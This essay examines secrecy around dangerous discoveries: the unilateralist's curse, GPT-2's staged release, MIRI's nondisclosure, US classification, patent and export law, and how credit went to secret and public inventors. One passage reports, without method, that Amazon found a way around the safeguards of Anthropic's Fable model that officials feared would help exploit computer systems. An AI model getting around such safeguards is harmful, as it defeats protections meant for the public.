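The worked example has one group of discoverers making one decision. If several groups hold the same result, any of them can end the secrecy for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that publication then becomes too likely, even if every group cares only about the common good. Each group estimates the value of publishing, and some estimates are too high. The most optimistic group acts on its estimate, however cautious the others are. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

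In their mathematical model, publishing has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each group's estimate is *V* plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose *V* is −1. A group will wrongly favor publication if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 0.159, so it gets it right with a probability of 0.841. The probability that at least one of *N* groups gets it wrong is 1 − 0.841ᴺ, which is 16 percent for one group, 29 percent for two, 50 percent for four and 82 percent for ten.

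The calculation assumes that the labs make mistakes independently. Labs whose staff trained at the same universities and read the same papers may make the same mistakes, so each additional lab would add less risk.

Groups can reduce the problem by comparing their reasons, although this may mean telling more people about the hazard. A group that cannot consult the others can demand stronger evidence before it publishes. It should weigh its own favorable estimate as if every other group had considered publishing and decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone group should publish whenever its estimate is above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four. Bostrom and colleagues also suggested a majority vote, or an imagined vote where a real one is impossible.

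The unilateralist's curse, where too much can be released because anyone can publish, works in reverse when publication needs unanimous consent. If a paper's authors, their employer and a government agency must each approve it, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it is published, so too much can be kept secret.

Historical cases don't clearly support the theory. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. Probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether publishing it had done harm. They also discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the documents would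 presumably have voted against the leak.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that people who acted alone may have done more good than harm over the centuries. It offers two possible explanations: successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and past scholars were often too deferential to authority, so a bias toward acting alone could have been a useful correction. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue against the earlier paper.

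They argued that that correction may be less useful now because scientists win honors for originality and for being first, which Merton's account of priority supports. The model assumes that each group cares only about the common good, but a real group also gains recognition by publishing first. The reward system of science therefore adds to the curse's pressure to publish.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

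In February 2019, OpenAI decided not to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

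OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give everyone else time to prepare. It used a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and keeps the riskier parts until later. In 2019, it released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Four universities and research centers studied the larger versions before the public could use them.

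The decision divided the field. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an article in the online magazine The Gradient, asked the company to release everything. Another Gradient article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model, but criticized the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

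By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had already spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a similar model in August, partly to show how easily a malicious person could do the same. In the worked example's terms, *r* was about six months for a public copy and less for a private one.

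The defenses were not ready when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months. OpenAI estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would have to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported a detection rate of about 95 percent for the company's best detector. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, it would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts.

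The delay did produce better evidence about the danger. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by three versions of GPT-2. The average score out of ten was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million, and 6.91 for the largest. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. More worryingly, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that further training on extremist writings made GPT-2 produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies.

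OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that people had discussed misusing GPT-2 but had made no visible progress toward doing it. OpenAI attributed the discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of its original announcement. The warning seems to have created an attention hazard, though apparently a harmless one, since the people involved showed little technical skill.

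It is hard to tell whether delaying GPT-2's full release prevented any harm. The absence of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because forum users did not misuse the smaller versions either, and the 774-million version was almost as convincing as the largest. But the monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

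The researchers lost little by keeping the weights secret. OpenAI's announcement named Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and their co-authors, and others could read and cite the technical paper while the weights were still withheld. Researchers can hold back the part of a result that attackers can use most easily and still publish the part that earns them recognition.

### When the danger is faster AI progress

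One reason to withhold AI research is to keep it from criminals and spies. Some researchers also fear that a result will help well-meaning developers build very powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined how openness affects the race between AI developers. If every developer can read the same papers and use the same code, the race becomes closer. Suppose the leading developer has built an AI system more capable than any human and needs six more months to make it safe. If it has a long lead, it can wait without being overtaken, but if its rivals are only weeks behind, waiting may let someone less careful take the lead.

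Bostrom also saw benefits in openness, which speeds up useful applications, makes it harder for a small group to keep AI's gains for itself, and lets outsiders catch safety problems that a secretive team might miss. He thought openness about basic research would do little harm while very advanced AI was still far off, because the information would spread before the final stage anyway. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, as long as it did not reveal too much about how to build more capable systems.

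The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, faced that difficulty. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares described a program begun the year before and announced that MIRI would no longer share its research by default. The program aimed to replace gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly but produce systems whose workings people could understand and direct.

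MIRI thought that advanced AI was likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, especially if developers built it with methods that are hard to interpret, and that time was short. Anyone who believes this has reason to be careful with a new and general way of building AI, since a developer might use it to make systems more powerful and ignore the safety features. The danger is less obvious in this case, however, because MIRI said it was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency.

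The same announcement invited software engineers to join. MIRI told them the program's broad aims, the names of the three researchers whose ideas had started it, and the programming language they would use, Haskell, but withheld the technical details. Soares admitted that most outsiders would see the work as only of academic interest, and that the case for it still rested on abstract arguments with few demonstrations. He advised engineers to judge by MIRI's earlier publications, since anyone who found those unexciting would probably not enjoy the new work either.

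This approach depended on a reputation that MIRI had earned by publishing. One of the publications Soares mentioned was on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. A new organization with no published work could not have made the same offer. An engineer who accepted could also expect little public credit, and Soares himself wrote that he was no longer spending much time on papers.

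The policy did not stop MIRI from hiring. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its late-2017 fundraiser, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019. These numbers are small and don't measure how many people stayed away because of the secrecy.

MIRI has since changed direction. According to a March 2026 copy of its research page on Longterm Wiki, MIRI now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through discussions with policymakers.

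MIRI's case for withholding was harder to test than OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2. OpenAI could look for misuse and count replications, but MIRI could hardly show that its unpublished ideas could have accelerated AI without revealing them. Secrecy also limited the good the program could do. MIRI hoped to pass its understanding to whoever eventually built advanced AI, but any safety method it found would protect nobody until those developers had it.

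### Rules for the whole field

OpenAI and MIRI each decided for itself, and other groups were free to decide differently. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that labs should talk to one another before they publish. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know how soon others would build similar models, and it was largely unable to find out how far their attempts had gone. A lab in that position can only guess at *r*. Solaiman and colleagues also recommended a clearer method for weighing risks against benefits, and a system in which outside researchers could pass one check and then study several unreleased models.

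Other sciences have made such decisions jointly. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to it until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for safer work. Bostrom and colleagues cited the pause as a way to lift the unilateralist's curse, along with a later agreement among scientific journals to screen papers that might help someone make biological weapons. Both relied on a community whose members were willing to follow the same rule.

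*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who can examine a model early. Foundation models are large models that other developers adapt to many uses. Examiners chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they write an unflattering report. A board would remove that fear, but more people would know about a model's dangerous abilities.

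A staged release can fail if the developer loses control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release (2023)* describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. The leak ended the stage meant to give the company time to look for problems, and the company could not withdraw the leaked weights as it could a hosted service.

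*Beyond the Binary (2026)* found no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights, and large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries. It proposed tiers of access, in which a developer would release more only after assessing the risks and showing that the model was safe.

Any such system would also affect who gets credit. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers could study the larger versions of GPT-2 months before others, which gave them a head start on the first papers. Solaiman and colleagues warned against letting private sharing put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage. A board that chose examiners only for their security arrangements might favor rich institutions and so bring more recognition to scientists who already have the most.

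## What can a government keep AI researchers from publishing?

A staged release board would depend on developers' cooperation, whereas a government can enforce secrecy with fines and prison. But no American law lets officials classify a private discovery just because they consider it dangerous. They have to rely on narrower powers, which apply depending on who owns the information, what it concerns, whether the inventor has applied for a patent, and whether a foreigner will receive it.

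| Legal instrument | What it covers | Privately funded AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order on classification, 2009 | Information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it | Not covered, unless a contract or similar agreement brings it in |
| NSDD-189, a presidential directive of 1985 | Basic research with federal funding | Not covered; the directive limits what agencies may restrict |
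| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material, whoever produces it | Covered only if it yields such data |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Inventions in patent applications | Covered if someone applies for a patent |
| Export controls | Controlled technology that goes abroad or to a foreign national | Covered, with exemptions for published research |

### What officials can classify

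The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still governs classification. Officials may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage they expect its disclosure to cause. They must be able to describe that damage, and the information must fall into one of eight categories. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 would fit at least two, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.

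The information must also belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. This condition protects most private research. Officials could not classify the result of Hanna's search for the chatbot string under this order if her company paid for the work and used its own staff and computers, but they could if she did the same work under a Pentagon contract.

The government's authority is less clear when a lab reports a private discovery to it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. An agency could classify its own analysis of the report, but receiving the report would not obviously give it control over what the lab already knew. The proposal to let the NSA see the labs' cryptographic findings first might therefore need the labs' agreement or another legal basis.

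Contractors and holders of federal grants have less freedom. If they produce something they believe needs classification, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A scientist can therefore start an unclassified project and learn only later that she is not allowed to publish the result.

The order exempts basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". That would cover much of machine learning theory, but it would give little protection to an attack on widely used encryption, which is plainly related to national security. Anthropic's lattice papers would be a harder case because they are basic mathematics but concern the problems that two government standards are based on.

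Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They must also set a date or event for its release, usually within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for matters such as the identities of spies. A leak does not automatically end the secrecy, so researchers may have to stay silent about their own results even after those results become public.

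National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1985, gives federally funded scientists some further protection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, the directive made classification the only way to limit disclosure of scientific research on security grounds. An agency that wants secrecy must therefore classify the work openly rather than pressure a university to keep unclassified results quiet. The Pentagon reaffirmed this policy in 2008, with an exception for restrictions that a statute, regulation or executive order requires, and again in 2010.

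The White House tightened research security in August 2026, but press accounts do not show that it withdrew the 1985 directive. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) describes plans for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of federally supported projects. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reports tighter limits on passing know-how in AI and other fields to China. The White House strategy also added quantum cryptography to the list of critical technologies that the government uses for export controls.

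### Nuclear secrets and *The Progressive*

The Atomic Energy Act does not have the ownership condition. It created a category called restricted data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection to the government.

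If a private lab's AI model produced a better nuclear bomb design, the design would be restricted data even before any official had seen it, but a new way to train AI or break a cipher would not be restricted data, however dangerous it was.

The government tested this power in 1979, when the Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, an activist, had compiled the article from public sources. In March, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily banned its publication.

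American courts rarely ban publication in advance, known as prior restraint, because it stops speech before anyone can hear it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. But in 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, because he thought wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped its case that September, after other publications printed similar information, and the article appeared in November.

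This is probably the closest precedent for a court order against a private AI lab. It shows that a judge may stop publication of dangerous technical information even when its author never had access to secrets. But Warren could rely on a statute about nuclear data, and Congress has passed no comparable statute for cryptanalysis. No higher court decided whether Warren was right.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

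An inventor can become subject to official secrecy just by applying for a patent. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Invention Secrecy Act applies even to private inventions that the government neither owns nor controls.

Nestor (2026) explains how patent secrecy orders work in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. Patent Office staff screen applications for sensitive subjects and refer some to a defense agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office imposes a secrecy order. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must then keep it secret, and the Patent Office cannot grant a patent until the order ends. In peacetime, agencies must renew an order every year, but they can do so indefinitely. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent and face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

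Inventors have trouble predicting which ideas will lead to a secrecy order, because the current list of sensitive subjects is secret. A 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable rafts, and a 2009 version included computers. An inventor can ask the government to lift an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may have to do so without knowing why it was issued.

The law also allows claims for compensation. In 1980 a congressional committee called this right "more illusory than real", since an inventor who cannot show anyone the invention will struggle to prove what it would have earned. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who invented a defense against heat-seeking missiles, appealed for years and then sued in 2014. The government lifted its orders and paid them $63,000 before trial. Nestor argues that the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints,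 but settlements like this one give the courts few chances to decide the question.

Most secrecy orders concern work that the government did or paid for. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new ones that year, almost three times as many as the year before. None of the 356 applied to a private inventor, compared with 25 in 2023 and one in 2022. The NSA requested two, after requesting none in the previous four years.

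*Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, gives a total of 6,543 orders for fiscal 2025, with 18 new ones on private inventors. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article with later additions, lists 102 new orders and 30 removals for the same year. Neither is an official source, but their figures are consistent with the Patent Office's count of 6,471 for the year before, since 6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543.

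An AI researcher can avoid patent secrecy orders by publishing a paper and never applying for a patent. Even one who wants a patent can often publish first and apply within a year, and an order issued after publication protects very little. The law therefore matters most to a company that keeps a method secret while seeking a patent on it.

### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Secrecy orders were one of several methods the government tried when university researchers began to publish on encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. The NSA acknowledged that they had worked without classified material but regarded the technique as classified.

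In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) without mentioning that he worked for the NSA. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference where he and his students would present more. Meyer warned that publishing such work, or discussing it with foreigners, could break the law on arms exports, which covered encryption.

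The IEEE went ahead with the talks. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that some students let their faculty advisers present their papers in order to have the universities' legal backing. Hellman spoke for two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood beside him on stage. The audience could still see whose work it was, but the students lost the chance to explain it themselves. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the NSA, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

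The NSA acted on two patent applications filed in October 1977. A foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee filed one of them, for an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the university. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order. The university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within months.

Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors also received a secrecy order in April 1978, on their patent application for the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for two-way radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* says the order came with no explanation of who had wanted secrecy or why.

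Part of the explanation emerged decades later in a declassified NSA history, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The agency's research division and the division that protected American communications both opposed classifying the invention. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, pointed out that the invention used well-known techniques and that it was "too late to try to close the door". The division that intercepted foreign communications wanted secrecy. Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and requested the order. The NSA withdrew the order months later, after the inventors took their case to the press.

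The disagreement shows how an agency's own interests can affect its estimate of danger. Officials who read foreign messages would have a harder job if the scrambler spread, while an unnecessary order would hurt the inventors. Nobody outside the government had to approve the decision.

Inman then tried persuasion, arguing in a January 1979 speech that unrestricted publication on cryptography could harm national security and asking academics for a dialogue. The NSA also sought a law to limit publication but, according to The Encryption Compendium, failed because this conflicted with the policies of Congress and the Carter administration. It settled for voluntary prepublication review, which a study group of the American Council on Education recommended in 1981. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not order them.

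Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from its recommendation. He argued that restraints would damage research outside the government, and that the NSA should protect its position by staying ahead of other cryptographers. In January 1982, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, urged scientists to consider similar reviews in other fields as well, including computing, and warned that they might otherwise face stricter laws.

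Academic cryptography kept growing under the voluntary scheme because professors could ignore the NSA's advice. Companies that depended on government business had more reason to comply. In 1989 Xerox, where Merkle now worked, agreed to the NSA's request not to publish his paper on new ciphers. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, who posted it online, so Merkle did not control when or how his ciphers became public. Frontier labs that sell to the government may also find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

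### Is computer code speech?

Courts eventually considered the export law that Meyer had warned about in his letter. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, designed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a license, because its rules treated encryption software as a weapon and anyone abroad could read what he posted.

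Bernstein sued in 1995. The next year, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to reach a court.

The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. As with *The Progressive*, the government backed down before a higher court could set a lasting precedent.

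*Bernstein v. United States* helps a researcher who wants to publish a paper or code more than one who wants to release an AI model. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so the government could argue that releasing them is closer to shipping a machine.

### Export controls and the June 2026 order

The Commerce Department now runs most export controls on civilian technology. Its rules exempt published information and basic research intended for publication, so an ordinary AI paper needs no license. But researchers can lose the basic research exemption if they accept national security limits on publication. Withheld work may therefore face stricter rules than published work. If a result involves controlled technology, sending it privately to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even though publishing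 it might not.

Export controls could affect responsible disclosure. Anthropic sent its HAWK attack privately to designers in the Netherlands before publishing it. If the Commerce Department put comparable attacks under export control, a lab might need a license to warn the foreign engineers who could fix the problem.

Commerce has also begun to control access to AI models. The Biden administration put some model weights under export control through its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. On June 12, 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate users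 by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two models were nearly the same, but Fable had stronger safeguards for public use. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reported that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around those safeguards. Officials feared this would let users exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

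Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department sent it as an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a license. The department had used such letters before to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called this one unprecedented in its breadth.

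The legal dispute is about whether using a model is the same as receiving its technology. Under the rule on "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. An employee who handles the model's weights plausibly receives the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights or the code.

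Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered the government's likely reply, that foreigners could train a rival model on millions of Fable's answers, and found it weak. The rules do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, though it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China.

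In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order had a plausible legal basis, at least for the weights and perhaps for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. He doubted that this basis justified a ban on all foreign use. He also warned that controls on weights could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, because those on temporary visas, unlike citizens and permanent residents, could not continue working.

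The order affected credit indirectly. It did not forbid anyone to publish a paper, but a researcher who loses access to a model cannot run new experiments on it or check a colleague's results. If Anthropic had been able to restore access only for Americans, others could have finished and signed work that its foreign staff had begun.

A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the government's reading of export law. Commerce soon let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 approved organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models.

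The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Limiting a product's release can also limit research, because outside researchers need access to a model before they can study it and publish what they find.

### How AI staff enter the classified system

Companies are also agreeing to work within the classified system. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI to use their technology on classified networks. *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (Barnes, 2026) reported that the Pentagon already had agreements with xAI, OpenAI and Google. The companies accepted "any lawful use" of their technology. Anthropic, whose model had been the first on those networks, had resisted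 that condition.

Running a finished model on a secret network requires only a few cleared engineers, and the research behind the model stays in private hands. Plans to train models on classified data would involve more people. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so officials might have to treat the weights as classified too. A researcher who discovered a better training method on such a project would have done the work for the government, which could classify the method.

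McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a presidential order of June 2, 2026, that asks developers to voluntarily share some new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The order also tells agencies, including the NSA, to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. An employee of a developer who helps with those tests may learn something important about her company's model that she cannot tell colleagues without security clearance.

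### Permission to publish, even on a résumé

People who receive a security clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement that can bind them for life. Those who work for intelligence agencies or see their most sensitive information usually also have to accept prepublication review. This review is legally required, unlike the voluntary scheme for cryptographers, and continues after they leave.

NSA Policy 1-30 applies to current and former staff, and the agency reviews résumés as well as books, articles and talks. A cryptographer who leaves the NSA for a university may so need permission to describe her last job to the hiring committee. An engineer who gets a clearance to install a company's model on a Pentagon network might not face the same rule, because her obligations depend on the agreements she signs and the information she sees.

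The 2009 order on classification gives such authors little help. It lets people with authorized access to information challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, and it protects them from retaliation. But the challenge process excludes documents that they must submit for prepublication review.

The Supreme Court upheld the duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the court still made Snepp give up his earnings from it because he had broken his agreement.

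In 2019 five former government employees challenged the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One of them, Timothy Edgar, had become an academic and wrote about surveillance and cybersecurity. The five argued that the rules were too vague, covered too much and set no firm deadlines, so that former officials censored themselves or waited months for an answer. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), relying on Snepp's case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2022.

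## Who gets the credit when a secret discovery is made again in public?

A duty of secrecy binds only the people who accepted it or were ordered to keep quiet. Anyone else can make the same discovery, publish it and become known as its discoverer. This happened with public-key cryptography, electronic computers, a powerful method of breaking ciphers and a way to sharpen telescope images. The secret work eventually became public in all four cases, so historians can compare the recognition that the secret and public discoverers received.

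### Public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography had three secret inventors, all at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British agency that intercepts foreign messages and protects British ones. James Ellis had the first idea. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), Ellis was inspired by an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who suggested that the recipient of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it. The caller needed no secret key, and Ellis wondered whether other messages could work the same way.

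By 1970 Ellis thought people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares the idea to a padlock that anyone can snap shut but only its owner can open. Ellis could not find a mathematical version. Clifford Cocks, a young Cambridge graduate, found one in 1973, using prime numbers. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also from Cambridge, found a different solution, which lets two people agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens.

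Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, divides by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4, does the same with 2⁴ = 16 and sends Alice 5. Alice raises Bob's 5 to her secret power and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share a number that neither of them sent. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could easily find the secret powers. Nobody has published a practical way to find them on ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

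Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976. Diffie had heard from a friend that another student, Ralph Merkle, was trying to let strangers communicate securely. He persuaded the friend that this was impossible, then went back to thinking about the problem himself. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method Cocks had found. It is now called RSA, after their initials.

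GCHQ said nothing for another 20 years. In December 1997 it released a history that Ellis had written in 1987, and Gutmann (1997) passed the news to a mailing list for cryptographers in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*. Ellis had died shortly before the release, on November 25. Some people with access to secrets had known much longer. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) notes that a secret NSA review cited all three men in 1986.

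The *New York Times* asked both sides about credit, in an article that UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) reproduces. Williamson said he had felt bad when others found the solution, but called his silence "just one of the restrictions you work under" in government. Hellman sympathized, saying "It must be really difficult for them to watch other people get the credit," but added that they had agreed to work in secret. Diffie recalled that when he met Ellis, some years before the disclosure, Ellis told him within the hour, "You did much more with this than we did."

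By Diffie's estimates, being credited with the invention earned him far more than the patent did. He put his total royalties at about $10,000, but said the invention had brought him 20 years of good jobs, worth more than a million dollars. Williamson could not have patented his version in Britain, where the law did not then protect mathematical formulas.

At first, outsiders had little except GCHQ's word for the dates. A note on an online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) refers readers to Ross Anderson, who questioned the agency's account. In a December 1977 paper, later released by the NSA and described on Cryptography Stack Exchange, Ellis mentioned that people were by then considering "non-secret encryption" for possible applications. That supports the British account but cannot prove priority, because Diffie and Hellman had published the year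 before. The Aperiodical reported that GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, later published two of Ellis's papers from 1970. These also came from the agency's own files, but Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

The public discoverers won the larger honors. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman received the 2002 Turing Award, and Diffie and Hellman received the 2015 award. Merkle shared neither, so publishing did not guarantee equal credit. Cocks became a fellow of the Royal Society in 2015. In 2021, more than 23 years after Ellis died, NSA added him, Cocks and Williamson to its Hall of Honor. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* records that they were honored for having "scooped" their counterparts outside government.

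### Colossus and ENIAC

During the Second World War, German commanders sent radio messages through a cipher machine that British codebreakers called Tunny. In early 1942 Bill Tutte, a young mathematician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, worked out its internal structure without ever seeing one. He also devised a statistical way to find its settings, but this needed far more counting than people could do by hand. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the Post Office, designed a machine called Colossus to do the counting electronically. It first ran in December 1943. Flowers said it had 2,400 vacuum tubes, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Thomas H. (Tommy) Flowers*, whereas earlier codebreaking machines had used electronics only in small parts.

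The University of Pennsylvania presented its own electronic machine, ENIAC, to the press in February 1946. Its designers, John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, became famous for building the first electronic computer, and Flowers was not free to object. An American court weakened their claim in 1973, when it canceled the ENIAC patent and ruled that they had taken basic ideas from the physicist John Atanasoff. The court did not consider Colossus, which was still secret.

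Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, began asking about the British machines while studying the history of computing. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) describes how the Cabinet Office invited him in during 1975 to discuss the first official release, a handful of photographs and a short statement naming Flowers and the mathematician Max Newman as the main designers. The government asked Randell to interview the people who had built Colossus and publish what they told him. When he presented the results at a conference in 1976, Mauchly was in the audience. Newcastle gave Flowers an honorary doctorate the next year.

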